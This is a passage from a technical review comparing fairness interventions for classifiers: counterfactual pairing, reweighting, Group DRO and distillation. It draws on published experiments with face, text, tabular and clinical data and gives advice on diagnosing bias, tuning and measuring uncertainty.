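| Repeated reweighting | 94.92 | 6.24 | 22.61 | 90.71 | 15.76 | 3.56 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 95.41 | 4.65 | 44.71 | 90.34 | 12.15 | 7.86 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 94.10 | 2.53 | 51.01 | 89.77 | 9.20 | 8.74 |

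Pairing removed three-quarters of the counterfactual gap on CelebA and half of it on LFW, more than any other method in the table. The equalized-odds gap rose by 3.9 points on CelebA and 1.1 points on LFW. Jung and colleagues say that pairing made this gap worse, but the evidence is weak because both increases are smaller than the standard deviation between seeds, which was 5.6 points for standard training on CelebA and 1.4 points for pairing on LFW.

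Pairing also made the predictions more consistent but not more accurate. On the edited CelebA photographs, the paired model was right 75.2% of the time, compared with 77.2% for standard training and 79.8% for reweighting.

Ordinary reweighting hardly changed the counterfactual gap on LFW but nearly halved it on CelebA, from 10.26% to 5.50%, a difference several times larger than the variation between seeds. Counterfactual augmentation reduced the CelebA gap slightly further, to 4.65%, but left the equalized-odds gap almost unchanged, while reweighting halved it. Jung and colleagues conclude that group methods reduce the equalized-odds gap but have "a minimal impact" on the counterfactual gap, which fits the reweighting result on LFW but not the one on CelebA.

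The results probably differ between the datasets because the label is more strongly associated with sex in CelebA than in LFW. Most blond people in CelebA are women, so sex helps a model to predict hair colour until the weights remove the association. In LFW, the small equalized-odds gap under standard training suggests that sex is only weakly associated with smiling, so the weights would all be close to 1 and change almost nothing. Predictions on LFW must change for some other reason when the program edits a face, and in some pairs the edit may have altered the smile itself.

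Subsampling did surprisingly poorly on CelebA in Jung and colleagues' comparison. In the benchmark of Idrissi and colleagues, subsampling by cell (each combination of sex and hair colour) was one of the best methods on the same photographs. Sagawa and colleagues' network had an average error of 11.1% when subsampled by cell, compared with 4.6% for Jung and colleagues' subsampled model. Jung and colleagues may have balanced coarser groups than the four cells, so their result is poor evidence against subsampling by cell.

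### Why a model that ignores sex can still treat the sexes differently

Jung and colleagues attribute the failure of pairing to features, such as hair length, that are correlated with sex but not caused by it. The edits are meant to change facial features and leave hair length unchanged, and pairing penalises only the differences an edit produces. A model can therefore learn to treat long hair as a sign of blond hair, pass every counterfactual test, and still fail to recognise blond men.

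They prove a limit on the resulting gap. Let X_Y be the parts of a picture that show the label, such as the colour of the hair, and let X_G and X_G′ be two versions of the parts that show its length. For a counterfactually fair classifier, every pair of a true label y and a prediction y′ satisfies

|P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 0, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 1, Y = y)| ≤ Σ P(X_Y | Y = y) · max |P(Ŷ = y′ | X_Y, X_G) − P(Ŷ = y′ | X_Y, X_G′)|

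where the sum runs over the possible values of X_Y and the maximum over all pairs of hair lengths. In words, the difference between the sexes cannot exceed the largest change in predictions that a change of hair length could cause, averaged over people with the same label.

The proof compares people who have the same label. The classifier does not use the facial features that show sex, and the causal model implies that hair colour looks the same on average in blond men and blond women. Only hair length can then produce different predictions for the two sexes.

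Suppose such a classifier recognises 95% of blond people with long hair and 55% of those with short hair. Changing the length of someone's hair changes the chance of a correct prediction by 40 percentage points, which is the limit in the theorem. If 90% of blond women and 10% of blond men have long hair, the true positive rates are

Women: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 55% = 91%

Men: 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 55% = 59%

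The gap is 32 points. It would be zero if long hair were equally common in both sexes, even though the classifier would still depend on hair length. So the theorem guarantees a small gap when a counterfactually fair model ignores hair length, but the gap isn't necessarily large when the model uses it.

Anthis and Veitch linked counterfactual fairness to equalized odds under certain causal assumptions. Jung and colleagues argue that photographs break one of these assumptions, because hair length can be related to apparent sex and to the rest of the picture. Their own theorem assumes that sex and the label are unrelated, which is doubtful for CelebA.

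Whether sex causes hair length also depends on what "sex" means. Jung and colleagues define it by visible biological traits, such as a beard, which do not determine hair length. If the definition includes social expectations, hair length could count as an effect of sex. A correct counterfactual would then change the hair too, and pairing would discourage the model from relying on it.

### The hair-length test

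To check the explanation, Jung and colleagues edited the hair in 160 CelebA photographs, 40 for each combination of sex and hair colour. They painted rough strokes by hand, using the hair colour to lengthen the hair or the background colour to shorten it. A diffusion model called SDEdit then turned the strokes into realistic hair or background.

Changing the hair length altered 15.3% of the predictions after standard training and 20.4% after pairing. This agrees with the explanation, but the difference is about eight photographs. Some of the altered predictions may also be reasonable, since shortening the hair leaves less of it to judge the colour from.

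A second experiment gives clearer evidence because the researchers controlled every association. They divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, into two groups of five. Random speckle stood in for sex and appeared in 80% of the pictures in one group and 20% in the other. A change of contrast stood in for hair length. It matched the speckle in 80% of pictures and had no other connection with the class.

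Changing the contrast altered 21.4% of the predictions after standard training and 41.5% after pairing. Jung and colleagues suggest that both distortions are easy clues, and that a network that cannot use one relies more on the other. When they varied the link between speckle and contrast, pairing always kept the counterfactual gap small, but its equalized-odds gap grew as the link strengthened.

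| Method | Accuracy | Counterfactual gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 78.01 | 17.90 | 27.46 |
| Subsampling | 74.77 | 16.42 | 25.73 |
| Reweighting | 76.53 | 12.15 | 18.94 |
| Repeated reweighting | 76.16 | 15.01 | 17.12 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 75.38 | 9.33 | 15.25 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 75.26 | 2.05 | 33.23 |

Augmentation reduced both gaps more than reweighting did here, but on CelebA it barely reduced the equalized-odds gap. One possible reason for the difference is the quality of the counterfactuals. Adding speckle to a picture produces an exact counterfactual, whereas many edited faces are wrong.

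In theory, reweighting should have had an advantage. The contrast change matches the class in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the pictures. Augmentation doesn't alter this figure, because it changes only the speckle. Reweighting removes the association between speckle and class, and with it the association between contrast and class, because the contrast depends only on the speckle. The network may have fitted its training pictures so closely that the weights lost some of their effect, as Sagawa and colleagues observed in other large networks.

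### Combining pairing with reweighting

Pairing and reweighting reduce different gaps, so a developer might use both. Jung and colleagues tried this by adding the pairing penalty to each group method. The last row of the table shows their own method, counterfactual knowledge distillation.

| Method | CelebA accuracy | Counterfactual gap | Equalized-odds gap | LFW accuracy | Counterfactual gap | Equalized-odds gap |
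|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampling and pairing | 94.54 | 2.40 | 37.97 | 88.70 | 6.13 | 4.26 |
| Reweighting and pairing | 95.19 | 4.67 | 25.56 | 90.87 | 15.24 | 6.16 |
| Repeated reweighting and pairing | 95.12 | 4.72 | 22.78 | 89.92 | 8.33 | 3.02 |
| Distillation | 93.08 | 4.44 | 13.23 | 89.26 | 7.94 | 1.88 |

Repeated reweighting with pairing was the most consistent of the simple combinations. Compared with standard training, it cut the counterfactual gap and the equalized-odds gap by more than half on both datasets and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On the distorted CIFAR-10 pictures, the counterfactual gap fell from 17.90% to 3.02% and the equalized-odds gap fell from 27.46 to 12.45 points.

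Adding pairing to ordinary reweighting achieved less. On CelebA, it reduced the counterfactual gap from 5.50% to 4.67%, a difference within the variation between seeds, and left the equalized-odds gap about the same. Accuracy was 95.19%, well above the minimum of about 93.6%, so a stronger penalty might have helped. Adding edited photographs to the reweighted training set, without the penalty, made almost no difference on either face dataset.

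Combining subsampling with pairing can work even when neither method works alone. On the CIFAR-10 images, the equalized-odds gap was 25.73 points with subsampling, 33.23 with pairing, and 9.08 with both.

### The distillation method

In knowledge distillation, a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network. Jung and colleagues' three-step method uses a model from standard training as the teacher, because in their tests such a model depended less on hair length than a paired model did.

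1. Train the teacher in the standard way.
2. Run each photograph x and its edited version x′ through the teacher, and average the two outputs. The average is the target t = ½(h_T(x) + h_T(x′)), where h_T is the teacher's logits or internal features.
3. Train the student to classify the original photographs and to give both versions an output close to the target.

With h for the student's logits or features, training minimises the average of

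ℓ(f(x), y) + ½μ(‖h(x) − t‖² + ‖h(x′) − t‖²) + λ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖²

The middle term gives both versions the same target, which makes their predictions similar, and it also passes on the teacher's weaker reliance on hair length. The last term is the ordinary pairing penalty.

Distillation had the smallest equalized-odds gap of any method in the study on all three datasets. On CelebA the gap was 13.23 points, compared with 51.01 for pairing alone, and editing the hair changed only 10.9% of the predictions. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points, to slightly below 98% of standard training's accuracy on the test photographs. The pairing term did not help on CelebA, where the distilled model reached a counterfactual gap of 4.31% and an accuracy of 94.12% without it. On LFW, it reduced the counterfactual gap from 12.42% to 7.94%.

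Distillation leads on one measure on CelebA, but it is less clearly the best method overall. A network trained with edited photographs, using a method that matches its internal features across groups, reached 93.78% accuracy, a counterfactual gap of 3.87% and an equalized-odds gap of 14.36 points.

When Jung and colleagues used a paired model as the teacher on CelebA, the student's equalized-odds gap rose from 13.23 to 34.49 points. On CIFAR-10, they tested the effect of bad edits by replacing some counterfactuals with pictures that had barely changed or whose label had changed too. With 60% bad counterfactuals, the equalized-odds gap rose from 7.30 to 14.94 points, still well below the 27.46 points under standard training. The counterfactual gap stayed near 3%, so a developer who watched only that measure would have missed this increase.

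### Edited images combined with Group DRO

In *Model Patching*, Goel, Gu and colleagues (2020) combined edited images with a version of Group DRO. They first trained CycleGAN, a pair of generators that learn to translate between two sets of pictures without matched examples. On CelebA, it learned to turn pictures of blond women into pictures of blond men and the reverse, and did the same for people who are not blond.

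They then trained a classifier on the original and translated pictures. To calculate its loss, they took the loss of the worse-performing subgroup in each class and averaged these across classes. They added a penalty when the predictions for different versions of a picture moved away from their average. The table compares this method with standard training and ordinary Group DRO. All figures are percentages, and each gap is the largest difference in accuracy between subgroups with the same label.

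| Method | CelebA, worst group | Largest gap | Waterbirds, worst group | Largest gap | Skin cancer, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.2 | 38.1 | 72.7 | 23.8 | 65.6 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 11.9 | 83.8 | 10.7 | 65.0 |
| Model patching | 83.9 | 8.1 | 89.1 | 1.0 | 77.5 |

Group DRO alone accounted for most of the improvement on CelebA. Model patching added 1.7 points to worst-group accuracy, less than the variation between Group DRO's runs. Goel and colleagues had removed many photographs of non-blond women to strengthen the link between sex and hair colour, so these figures are not comparable with those of Jung and colleagues.

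In the skin cancer data, coloured bandages appear in about half of the pictures of benign growths and in none of the malignant ones, so a classifier can learn that a bandage means there is no cancer. Reweighting cannot balance the data, because there are no malignant pictures with bandages to count more heavily. Goel and colleagues instead translated benign pictures between versions with and without bandages, and accuracy on malignant growths rose from about 65% to 79%.

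The main experiments did not include a model trained on translated pictures without Group DRO, so they cannot separate the effects of the two. A further test on Waterbirds suggests that the learned translations mattered less than one might expect. Replacing them with ordinary distortions such as rotations and flips lowered the best worst-group accuracy only from 89.1% to 88.5%, but raised the largest gap from 3.1 to 6.5 points.

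Penalizing inconsistent predictions between versions may have been safer here than in Jung and colleagues' experiment because CycleGAN copies whatever distinguishes the two sets of pictures. If blond women in the data have longer hair than blond men, the translation probably changes the hair as well as the face. The penalty then discourages the classifier from using either.

### Swapping words or weighting examples

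For text, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, compared swapping gendered words with reweighting, using a dataset of 12,097 tweets. Experts had labelled about a quarter of the tweets sexist. A model trained on them may classify "You are a good woman" as sexist. For swapping, the researchers added 2,723 tweets with the gendered words changed. For reweighting, they used the equivalent of Kamiran and Calders's formula, with the gendered words in each tweet in place of the sensitive attribute.

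Zhang and colleagues derive these weights by treating the real tweets as a sample, distorted by prejudice, from a hypothetical unprejudiced world where gendered words are unrelated to the label. If a tweet's chance of entering the sample depends only on its label and its gendered words, the weights recover the average loss in the unprejudiced world.

Each model was tested on held-out tweets and on template sentences that use the same wording for men and women. The last two columns sum the gaps between each gender's error rate and the overall rate on the templates.

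| Method | AUC, tweets | AUC, templates | False positive difference | False negative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.920 | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.204 |
| Gender swaps | 0.911 | 0.651 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| Weights | 0.897 | 0.686 | 0.057 | 0.086 |

Swapping and weighting each removed more than half of each difference. Swapping did better on false negatives, and the two were statistically indistinguishable on false positives. Weighting ranked the template sentences better but lost more accuracy on real tweets. Zhang and colleagues attribute swapping's weaker ranking to unrealistic sentences such as "He gives birth".

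The templates suit the swapping method because they differ only in the words it swaps. The error differences are therefore closer to a counterfactual gap than to a gap between real groups of tweets, which the experiment did not measure. Standard training also did surprisingly well on this measure when it used word embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to remove gender stereotypes. Its false positive difference was only 0.049, though its AUC on the templates fell to 0.624.

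Zhang and colleagues consider swapping impractical with many groups, so they compared weighting with adding 4,620 real comments, chosen to balance the labels, to a set of Wikipedia comments that covers 50 identities. Weighting reduced the false positive difference, now summed over all 50 identities, from 7.41 to 4.80, and the extra comments reduced it to 5.29. Weighting is therefore a competitive choice when new labelled examples are expensive.

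### Counterfactual balancing and reweighting together

Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024) used both counterfactual texts and resampling to correct classifiers that they could not retrain (*Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*). They fed the scores of three existing safety classifiers into a small random forest, which makes the final decision about hateful or violent text. They used a language model to rewrite each training text that mentioned an identity group so that it mentioned the other groups in the same category. They then resampled the texts to include more that mentioned the groups a preliminary model had treated worst.

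The share of new samples drawn from group i is

p_i = exp(βL_i) / Σ exp(βL_j)

L_i is the group's average harm score for harmless texts and one minus that average for harmful texts. If two groups have L_i values of 0.3 and 0.5, setting β = 1 draws 45% of the samples from the first group and 55% from the second, while β = 10 draws 12% and 88%.

The combined method reduced the counterfactual gap by 66.2% for hate and 61.9% for violence. This gap is the variance of the scores given to versions of the same text, averaged over all texts. On the original test set, a measure of how well the model ranks harmful texts fell by 1.8% for hate and 0.1% for violence. On a test set balanced across identities, the same measure rose by about 14% for hate and by 11% or 13% for violence (the paper gives both figures).

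Sturman and colleagues did not train one model with only the rewritten texts and another with only the resampling, so these results do not show which helped more. When they raised β from 1 to 500, the largest difference between groups' average scores on harmful texts about sexual orientation fell from 0.122 to 0.070. Because β = 1 samples the groups almost equally, sampling the worst-treated groups more often seems to have helped even after the rewriting had balanced the data.

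When the resampled harmless texts had a weight of 0.01, their counterfactual gap was about 21 times its original size. With a weight of 1, it was 30% below the original. This weight changes how much harmless texts count overall as well as the balance between groups, so the improvement cannot be attributed to group balancing alone.

### Tabular and clinical data

The evidence for tabular data is less direct. Heilmann and colleagues trained a network to satisfy logical rules, including counterfactual fairness. They compared it with three other counterfactual methods on the Adult, COMPAS and law school data, but not with reweighting. Rosenblatt and Witter compared causal algorithms with corrections to a model's predictions, which also differ from reweighting.

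*Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) describes a broader benchmark of 18 versions of 13 fair classification methods on three datasets. Methods that change the training data or the predictions all use logistic regression, and the baseline is logistic regression with no fairness constraint. The benchmark scores methods on causal quantities as well as gaps between groups. A shared classifier and shared measures make it easier to attribute a difference in results to the fairness method.

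In *Data Augmentation via Diffusion Model to Enhance AI Fairness*, Blow, Qian and colleagues (2024) generated new records that resemble those in the Adult dataset. They did not change the race or sex of any real person, so these records are not counterfactual examples. For logistic regression, adding 150,000 of them reduced the demographic-parity gap between racial groups only from 24.4 to 21.8 percentage points. Reweighting the original data reduced it to 5.2 points, and combining the two reduced it to 1.3. These figures may be unreliable, because they also report perfect accuracy for a decision tree after reweighting, which is implausible on this dataset and suggests an error in the experiment.

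Reweighting can also target causal fairness. *Causal Fairness-Guided Dataset Reweighting using Neural Networks* (Zhao, Broelemann and Ruggieri, 2023) describes a method that uses three neural networks. One has the structure of the causal graph, another has the structure of the graph after an intervention, and the third, a discriminator, guides the choice of weights. In the paper's experiments, the weighted data met causal fairness criteria while staying close to the original data. The method needs a causal graph, so it lacks one of the main practical advantages of ordinary reweighting.

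In medicine, the main results come from separate studies, such as those of Pfohl and colleagues on counterfactual penalties and Davoudi and colleagues on reweighting. The studies differ in their patients, outcomes and fairness measures, so the sizes of the improvements cannot be compared. A hospital choosing between the methods would have to train models with both on its own records.

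## Choosing a method and checking the trained model

*Ten simple rules for building and maintaining a responsible data science workflow* (Stoudt, Jernite and colleagues, 2024) points out that the right remedy for a gap between groups depends on its cause. A developer should therefore test for too few examples, direct dependence on the sensitive attribute A, and biased labels before choosing a method.

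### Finding the cause of the gap

Learning curves test for a shortage of examples. The developer trains the model on random subsets of increasing size, several times at each size, and plots each group's error on held-out examples. Chen and colleagues fit each group's curve with

error = αn^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of training examples, α and β describe how the error falls, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If the groups' curves are converging, more examples should narrow the gap. If they have flattened at different levels, the developer needs better features or a different model.

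On the Adult census data, the gap between men's and women's false negative rates fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The fitted curves predict that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. In intensive-care records, Chen and colleagues estimated that more data would not reduce errors for cancer patients, whose error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. They recommended adding features such as laboratory results. As *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) points out, these forecasts assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. Records from a different hospital may come from a different distribution.

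The developer can test for direct dependence by changing A in the input and counting how many predictions change. In a table this means editing one column, and in text or images it means the swaps and edits described earlier. A model that passes may still rely on proxies, so the developer should also train a second model to predict A from the other features. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured the AUC of such models, which is 0.5 when the features contain no information about A and 1 when they determine it completely. The AUC was 0.93 for sex in Adult and 0.68 for race in a set of American employment records.

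Biased labels do more harm when other features are strong proxies for the group. When Ceccon and colleagues changed 20% of the positive labels for women in Adult to negative, the gap in true positive rates between the sexes rose from 8 to 21 points. The same change for the disadvantaged racial group in the employment records left the gap at 5 points. A model that cannot tell the groups apart has to apply the pattern it learns from one group's correct labels to the other. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports similar results for medical images after mislabelling 25% of one group's positive cases. Performance did not fall significantly where the AUC for identifying the group was below 0.9.

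A shortage of examples from one group mattered much less in Ceccon and colleagues' experiments. Removing 80% of the women from the Adult training data raised the true positive gap only from 8 to 9 points, but removing all of them raised it to 21. This is compatible with the learning curves from Chen and colleagues, who reduced the data for both sexes at once.

Biased labels are the hardest cause to detect because an ordinary test set contains the same bias as the training set, so a label audit needs outside evidence. The developer can draw a random sample from each group, ask experts to judge the cases from fuller records, and compare how often the recorded labels were wrong in each group. The developer can also compare the labels with a second outcome closer to the real goal, such as the number of chronic conditions instead of health care costs.

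Ceccon and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no clean labels. They base it on how much better the model ranks positives above negatives in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged one. This measure rose with the share of corrupted labels on nearly every dataset, but they give no threshold for concern and acknowledge that a real difference between groups can look the same as bias.

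| Finding | What to try first |
|---|---|
| The groups' learning curves are converging | More examples, especially from the worse-off group |
| The curves are flat but far apart | Better features or a different model |
| A feature predicts the label only by accident | Reweighting or subsampling by that feature and the label |
| Predictions change when A changes | Counterfactual augmentation or pairing |
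| Labels are wrong more often in one group | A corrected or different label |

### What each method needs

A missing requirement can rule out a method whatever its results elsewhere.

| Method | When it needs A | Causal graph | Counterfactual examples | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Training | No | No | About the same as standard training |
| Subsampling | Training | No | No | Less than standard training |
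| Group DRO | Training | No | No | More, mainly for tuning |
| Training on what A does not cause | Training, and usually prediction | Yes, usually with equations | No | Little extra for residuals, more for sampled background factors |
| Counterfactual augmentation | When making the counterfactuals | Only if a causal model produces them | Yes | About double with one counterfactual per example, plus the cost of making them |
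| Counterfactual pairing | When making the counterfactuals | Only if a causal model produces them | Yes | As for augmentation |

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) warn in *ABCFair*, a benchmark of fairness methods, that organisations often cannot obtain sensitive information for every prediction. Such an organisation could not use the residual method, even if it had a causal graph that experts accept. Before using augmentation or pairing, the developer should have people check a sample of the counterfactuals, since most of the edited faces in Jung and colleagues' study failed such a check.

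If several methods remain possible, reweighting or subsampling by group and label is a sensible starting point because both require few resources and are easy to reverse. Pairing is worth adding when individual consistency matters and the counterfactuals are good. In the direct comparison on faces, combining pairing with repeated reweighting reduced both kinds of gap.

### Setting the penalty or the weights

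The developer should choose the fairness measures, the groups and the lowest acceptable accuracy before seeing any results. Stoudt and colleagues recommend registering the fairness measure in advance, in consultation with the people affected. Otherwise a developer can try many measures and report one that makes the model look fair.

Tuning then takes four steps.

1. Train the model at several penalty strengths, including zero, with several random seeds for each.
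2. On validation data, plot accuracy against the counterfactual gap, and plot it again against a subgroup gap such as the difference in true positive rates.
3. Discard every setting below the accuracy floor.
4. Choose among the rest using limits on both gaps, then test the chosen model once on data that played no part in the choice.

These invented results show why one plot is not enough.

| Penalty λ | Accuracy | Counterfactual gap | True positive gap |
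|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 12% | 9 points |
| 0.1 | 89.7% | 7% | 7 points |
| 1 | 89.0% | 3% | 8 points |
| 10 | 87.1% | 1% | 13 points |

Choosing λ by the counterfactual gap alone would lead to λ = 10, which has the largest true positive gap. If the model must have an accuracy of at least 88.5%, a counterfactual gap of at most 5% and a true positive gap of at most 8 points, only λ = 1 qualifies.

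Weights can be tuned in the same way by raising each one to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 gives standard training and a power of 1 gives the full weights. At 0.5, a weight of 1.60 becomes 1.26.

Several seeds are necessary because fairness measures vary more than accuracy does. In *FFB*, a benchmark of 45,079 experiments, Han, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained a standard model on Adult ten times with different seeds and data splits. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, while the equalized-odds gap between the sexes averaged 14.2 points with a standard deviation of 3.1. They also found that a stronger penalty generally reduced unfairness, except in adversarial debiasing, which trains a second network to detect A from the predictions and was hard to control.

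Some methods cannot meet a strict fairness limit at any setting. Defrance and colleagues predicted public health insurance coverage and compared true positive rates by sex, age and race, one attribute at a time. Resampling did not meet any of their three limits. One method that adds a fairness penalty to the loss met all three without lowering the AUC of 81.2%.

### How much small groups can mislead

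A true positive rate p measured on n actual positives has a 95% confidence interval of about

p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 200 positives and a rate of 80%, the margin of error is 5.5 percentage points. The variances add when two such groups are compared, so the margin for the difference between their rates is 1.96√(0.16/200 + 0.16/200), or 7.8 points. A measured gap of 7 points could therefore reflect no real gap or one of nearly 15 points.

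Only positives count towards n, so a group in which 10% of people are positive needs 2,000 members to include 200 positives. Reducing the margin on the difference to 5 points takes about 490 positives in each group, and 2 points takes about 3,070.

Even a large test set can contain too few people to measure a group's error rate precisely. On the Adult dataset, Chen and colleagues measured false negative rates of 38.8% for men and 44.8% for women, with margins of error of 2.6 and 6.4 points. The 6-point gap has a margin of error of 6.9 points, so it is not statistically significant. The test set had about 6,500 people, but only around 240 were women with high incomes, the group used to calculate the women's false negative rate.

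The counterfactual gap has the same problem. Jung and colleagues had about 230 pairs for CelebA. If predictions change on 10% of 230 pairs, the margin of error is 3.9 points. The formula is unreliable for very small groups or rates near 0% or 100%, so these cases need exact binomial methods. Ceccon and colleagues suggest using scarce, carefully labelled examples from disadvantaged groups for testing rather than training, since extra training examples often made little difference.

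Comparing two models' gaps requires a separate test, because a significant gap and an insignificant one may not differ significantly from each other. The comparison must also account for the direction of each gap. If the first model favours men by 6 points and the second favours women by 5, the signed gaps differ by 11 points, but the second model is only 1 point closer to equality. Chen and colleagues therefore test both the difference and the sum of the signed gaps, and conclude that the gaps differ in size only if both results are significantly different from zero. When both models are tested on the same cases, the developer can instead resample those cases many times and recalculate both gaps each time, which accounts for the shared data.

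### Signs that a model has become fairer in name only

Suppose a screening model detects 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. Lowering the first rate to 70% closes the gap but helps nobody. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. A fairness measure that records only the difference between groups doesn't show whether the gap closed this way or because the worse-off group's rate improved. The paper proposes minimum rates instead, for example that the model must detect at least 85% of cancers in every group.

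The simplest check is to list each group's rates before and after the change. A loss for the better-off group may be necessary for the other group to gain, so it is not always levelling down. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found that, on tabular data, eight methods generally lowered selection and true positive rates for the privileged group and raised them for the other. Earlier studies of images and text more often found that both groups did worse. In Pfohl and colleagues' hospital experiments, most groups also did worse under the strongest penalty.

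Levelling down can also happen in a deployed system. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers advertisements for opportunities such as housing and jobs. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change reduced differences between groups on the settlement's measures, but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the advertisements.

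Errors can also move to a group that nobody measured, as when weighting by neighbourhood worsened racial bias in the pain study. Defrance and colleagues found that measured bias depends heavily on how people are grouped. They calculated how far each group's average score was from the overall average, as a percentage of the overall average. For a standard model, the largest gap was 5% with two broad groups, 17% with sex, age and race considered separately, and 48% with combinations of the three. Part of the 48% may be noise, since the combined groups are smaller.

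Splitting the data by an ordinary feature, such as occupation, can also reveal hidden gaps. Chen and colleagues did this with the Adult data and found that among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men.

A small counterfactual gap may be misleading if the model's scores have become nearly constant. To check for this, the developer should compare the spread of scores and the AUC with those from standard training.

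### Testing the causal assumptions

A model trained on background factors may be unfair if the causal model omits a hidden common cause. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) gives a way to estimate how unfair it could be. In the paper's example, which uses the law school data, race affects both college grades and the entrance exam score, and grades also affect the exam score. The original model assumes that the error terms for grades and exam scores are independent, but a hidden factor such as family support could influence both grades and scores, which would make the error terms correlated.

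The analysis proceeds as follows.

1. Fit the original equations with independent errors, and train the predictor on the residuals.
2. Choose a correlation p between the errors, and fit the equations again with that correlation.
3. Use the new equations to compute each student's counterfactual grades and exam score.
4. Calculate residuals for these counterfactuals with the original equations, and feed them to the predictor.
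5. Record the average squared change in the predictions, and repeat for other values of p.

If the original equations were right, the predictions would not change. The data cannot determine p, so the developer plots the unfairness over a range of values of p and asks experts how strong the hidden factor could plausibly be. With more than two features, an optimisation program searches for the set of correlations that produces the most unfairness within a chosen limit.

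On the law school data, unfairness rose quickly at small correlations, grew slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that numerical problems caused the final rise. They found a similar pattern when they used a British survey of health service staff to predict health from three measures of satisfaction at work. On both datasets, the fair predictor had lower unfairness scores than ordinary models at every correlation tested. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because they scored the ordinary models by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's, not by how much those predictions changed under the new equations.

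The test can also miss errors in the causal model. If the equations are linear and race is independent of the error terms, changing p changes how much of race's effect on exam scores passes through grades, but not the total effect. The counterfactuals then stay the same, and the test shows no unfairness. A path-specific method could still be badly wrong, because it depends on how much of the effect passes through grades.

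### When accuracy penalises the fairer model

If the labels are biased, a minimum accuracy requirement based on them could rule out the better model. Suppose 100 students from one group will pass a course, but prejudiced raters mark 15 of them as likely to fail. Measured against the raters' labels, a model that correctly predicts 100 passes makes 15 errors, while a model that copies the raters makes none.

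Defrance and colleagues tested this with records of 856 students that include both human predictions of their results and the actual results. They trained models on the human predictions. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against those predictions but more accurate when measured against the actual results. The methods that had appeared to offer the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy did worse on the actual results. The dataset is small, but Anthis and Veitch saw a similar reversal in their simulations.

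If a label audit finds bias, the developer should check whether the model meets the accuracy floor on the audited sample, with a confidence interval, and report accuracy on the recorded labels separately. If no better labels exist, a small loss of measured accuracy is weak evidence against a fairness method.

### What benchmarks can and cannot settle

Published accuracy figures are rarely comparable across papers. Han and colleagues list five papers whose reported accuracy on the Adult dataset ranges from about 68% to 85%, and attribute such differences to inconsistent data preparation and splits. They recommend using the same preparation for every method and repeating each experiment.

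They also found that some popular datasets have little bias to remove. On one large census dataset, standard training produced a demographic-parity gap between races of 1.35 points, with a standard deviation of 1.17. A small gap after applying a fairness method to such data is weak evidence that the method reduces bias.

Defrance and colleagues add that a benchmark must match the intended use, including whether people will see a score or only a decision. In their tests, a method that sets a separate cut-off for each group kept accuracy at about 79% on yes-or-no decisions, but its AUC on scores was only about 70%, compared with 81% for standard training.

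Neither benchmark shows whether counterfactual training or reweighting is the better choice, because Han and colleagues tested only methods that change training to meet group fairness criteria, and Defrance and colleagues left causal fairness to future work.

### What healthcare developers have tried

*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022. Nine used resampling or reweighting, and four removed the sensitive attribute. All 35 measured fairness between groups. None used an individual or counterfactual measure, although Pfohl and colleagues had published their counterfactual experiments in 2019.

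Thirty of the studies reported that their method reduced bias, including every study that changed the training data or the training procedure. This evidence is weaker than it appears because the studies had no common standard for success, and none consulted patients or other stakeholders about how large a reduction would matter. Gadhoumi and colleagues also suspect that researchers were more likely to publish successes than failures.

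None of the studies tested its method in a real clinical setting. A hospital can begin such a test without risk to patients through silent evaluation, in which the model runs on current cases but staff do not see its predictions. The hospital can then compare error rates between groups of its own patients.
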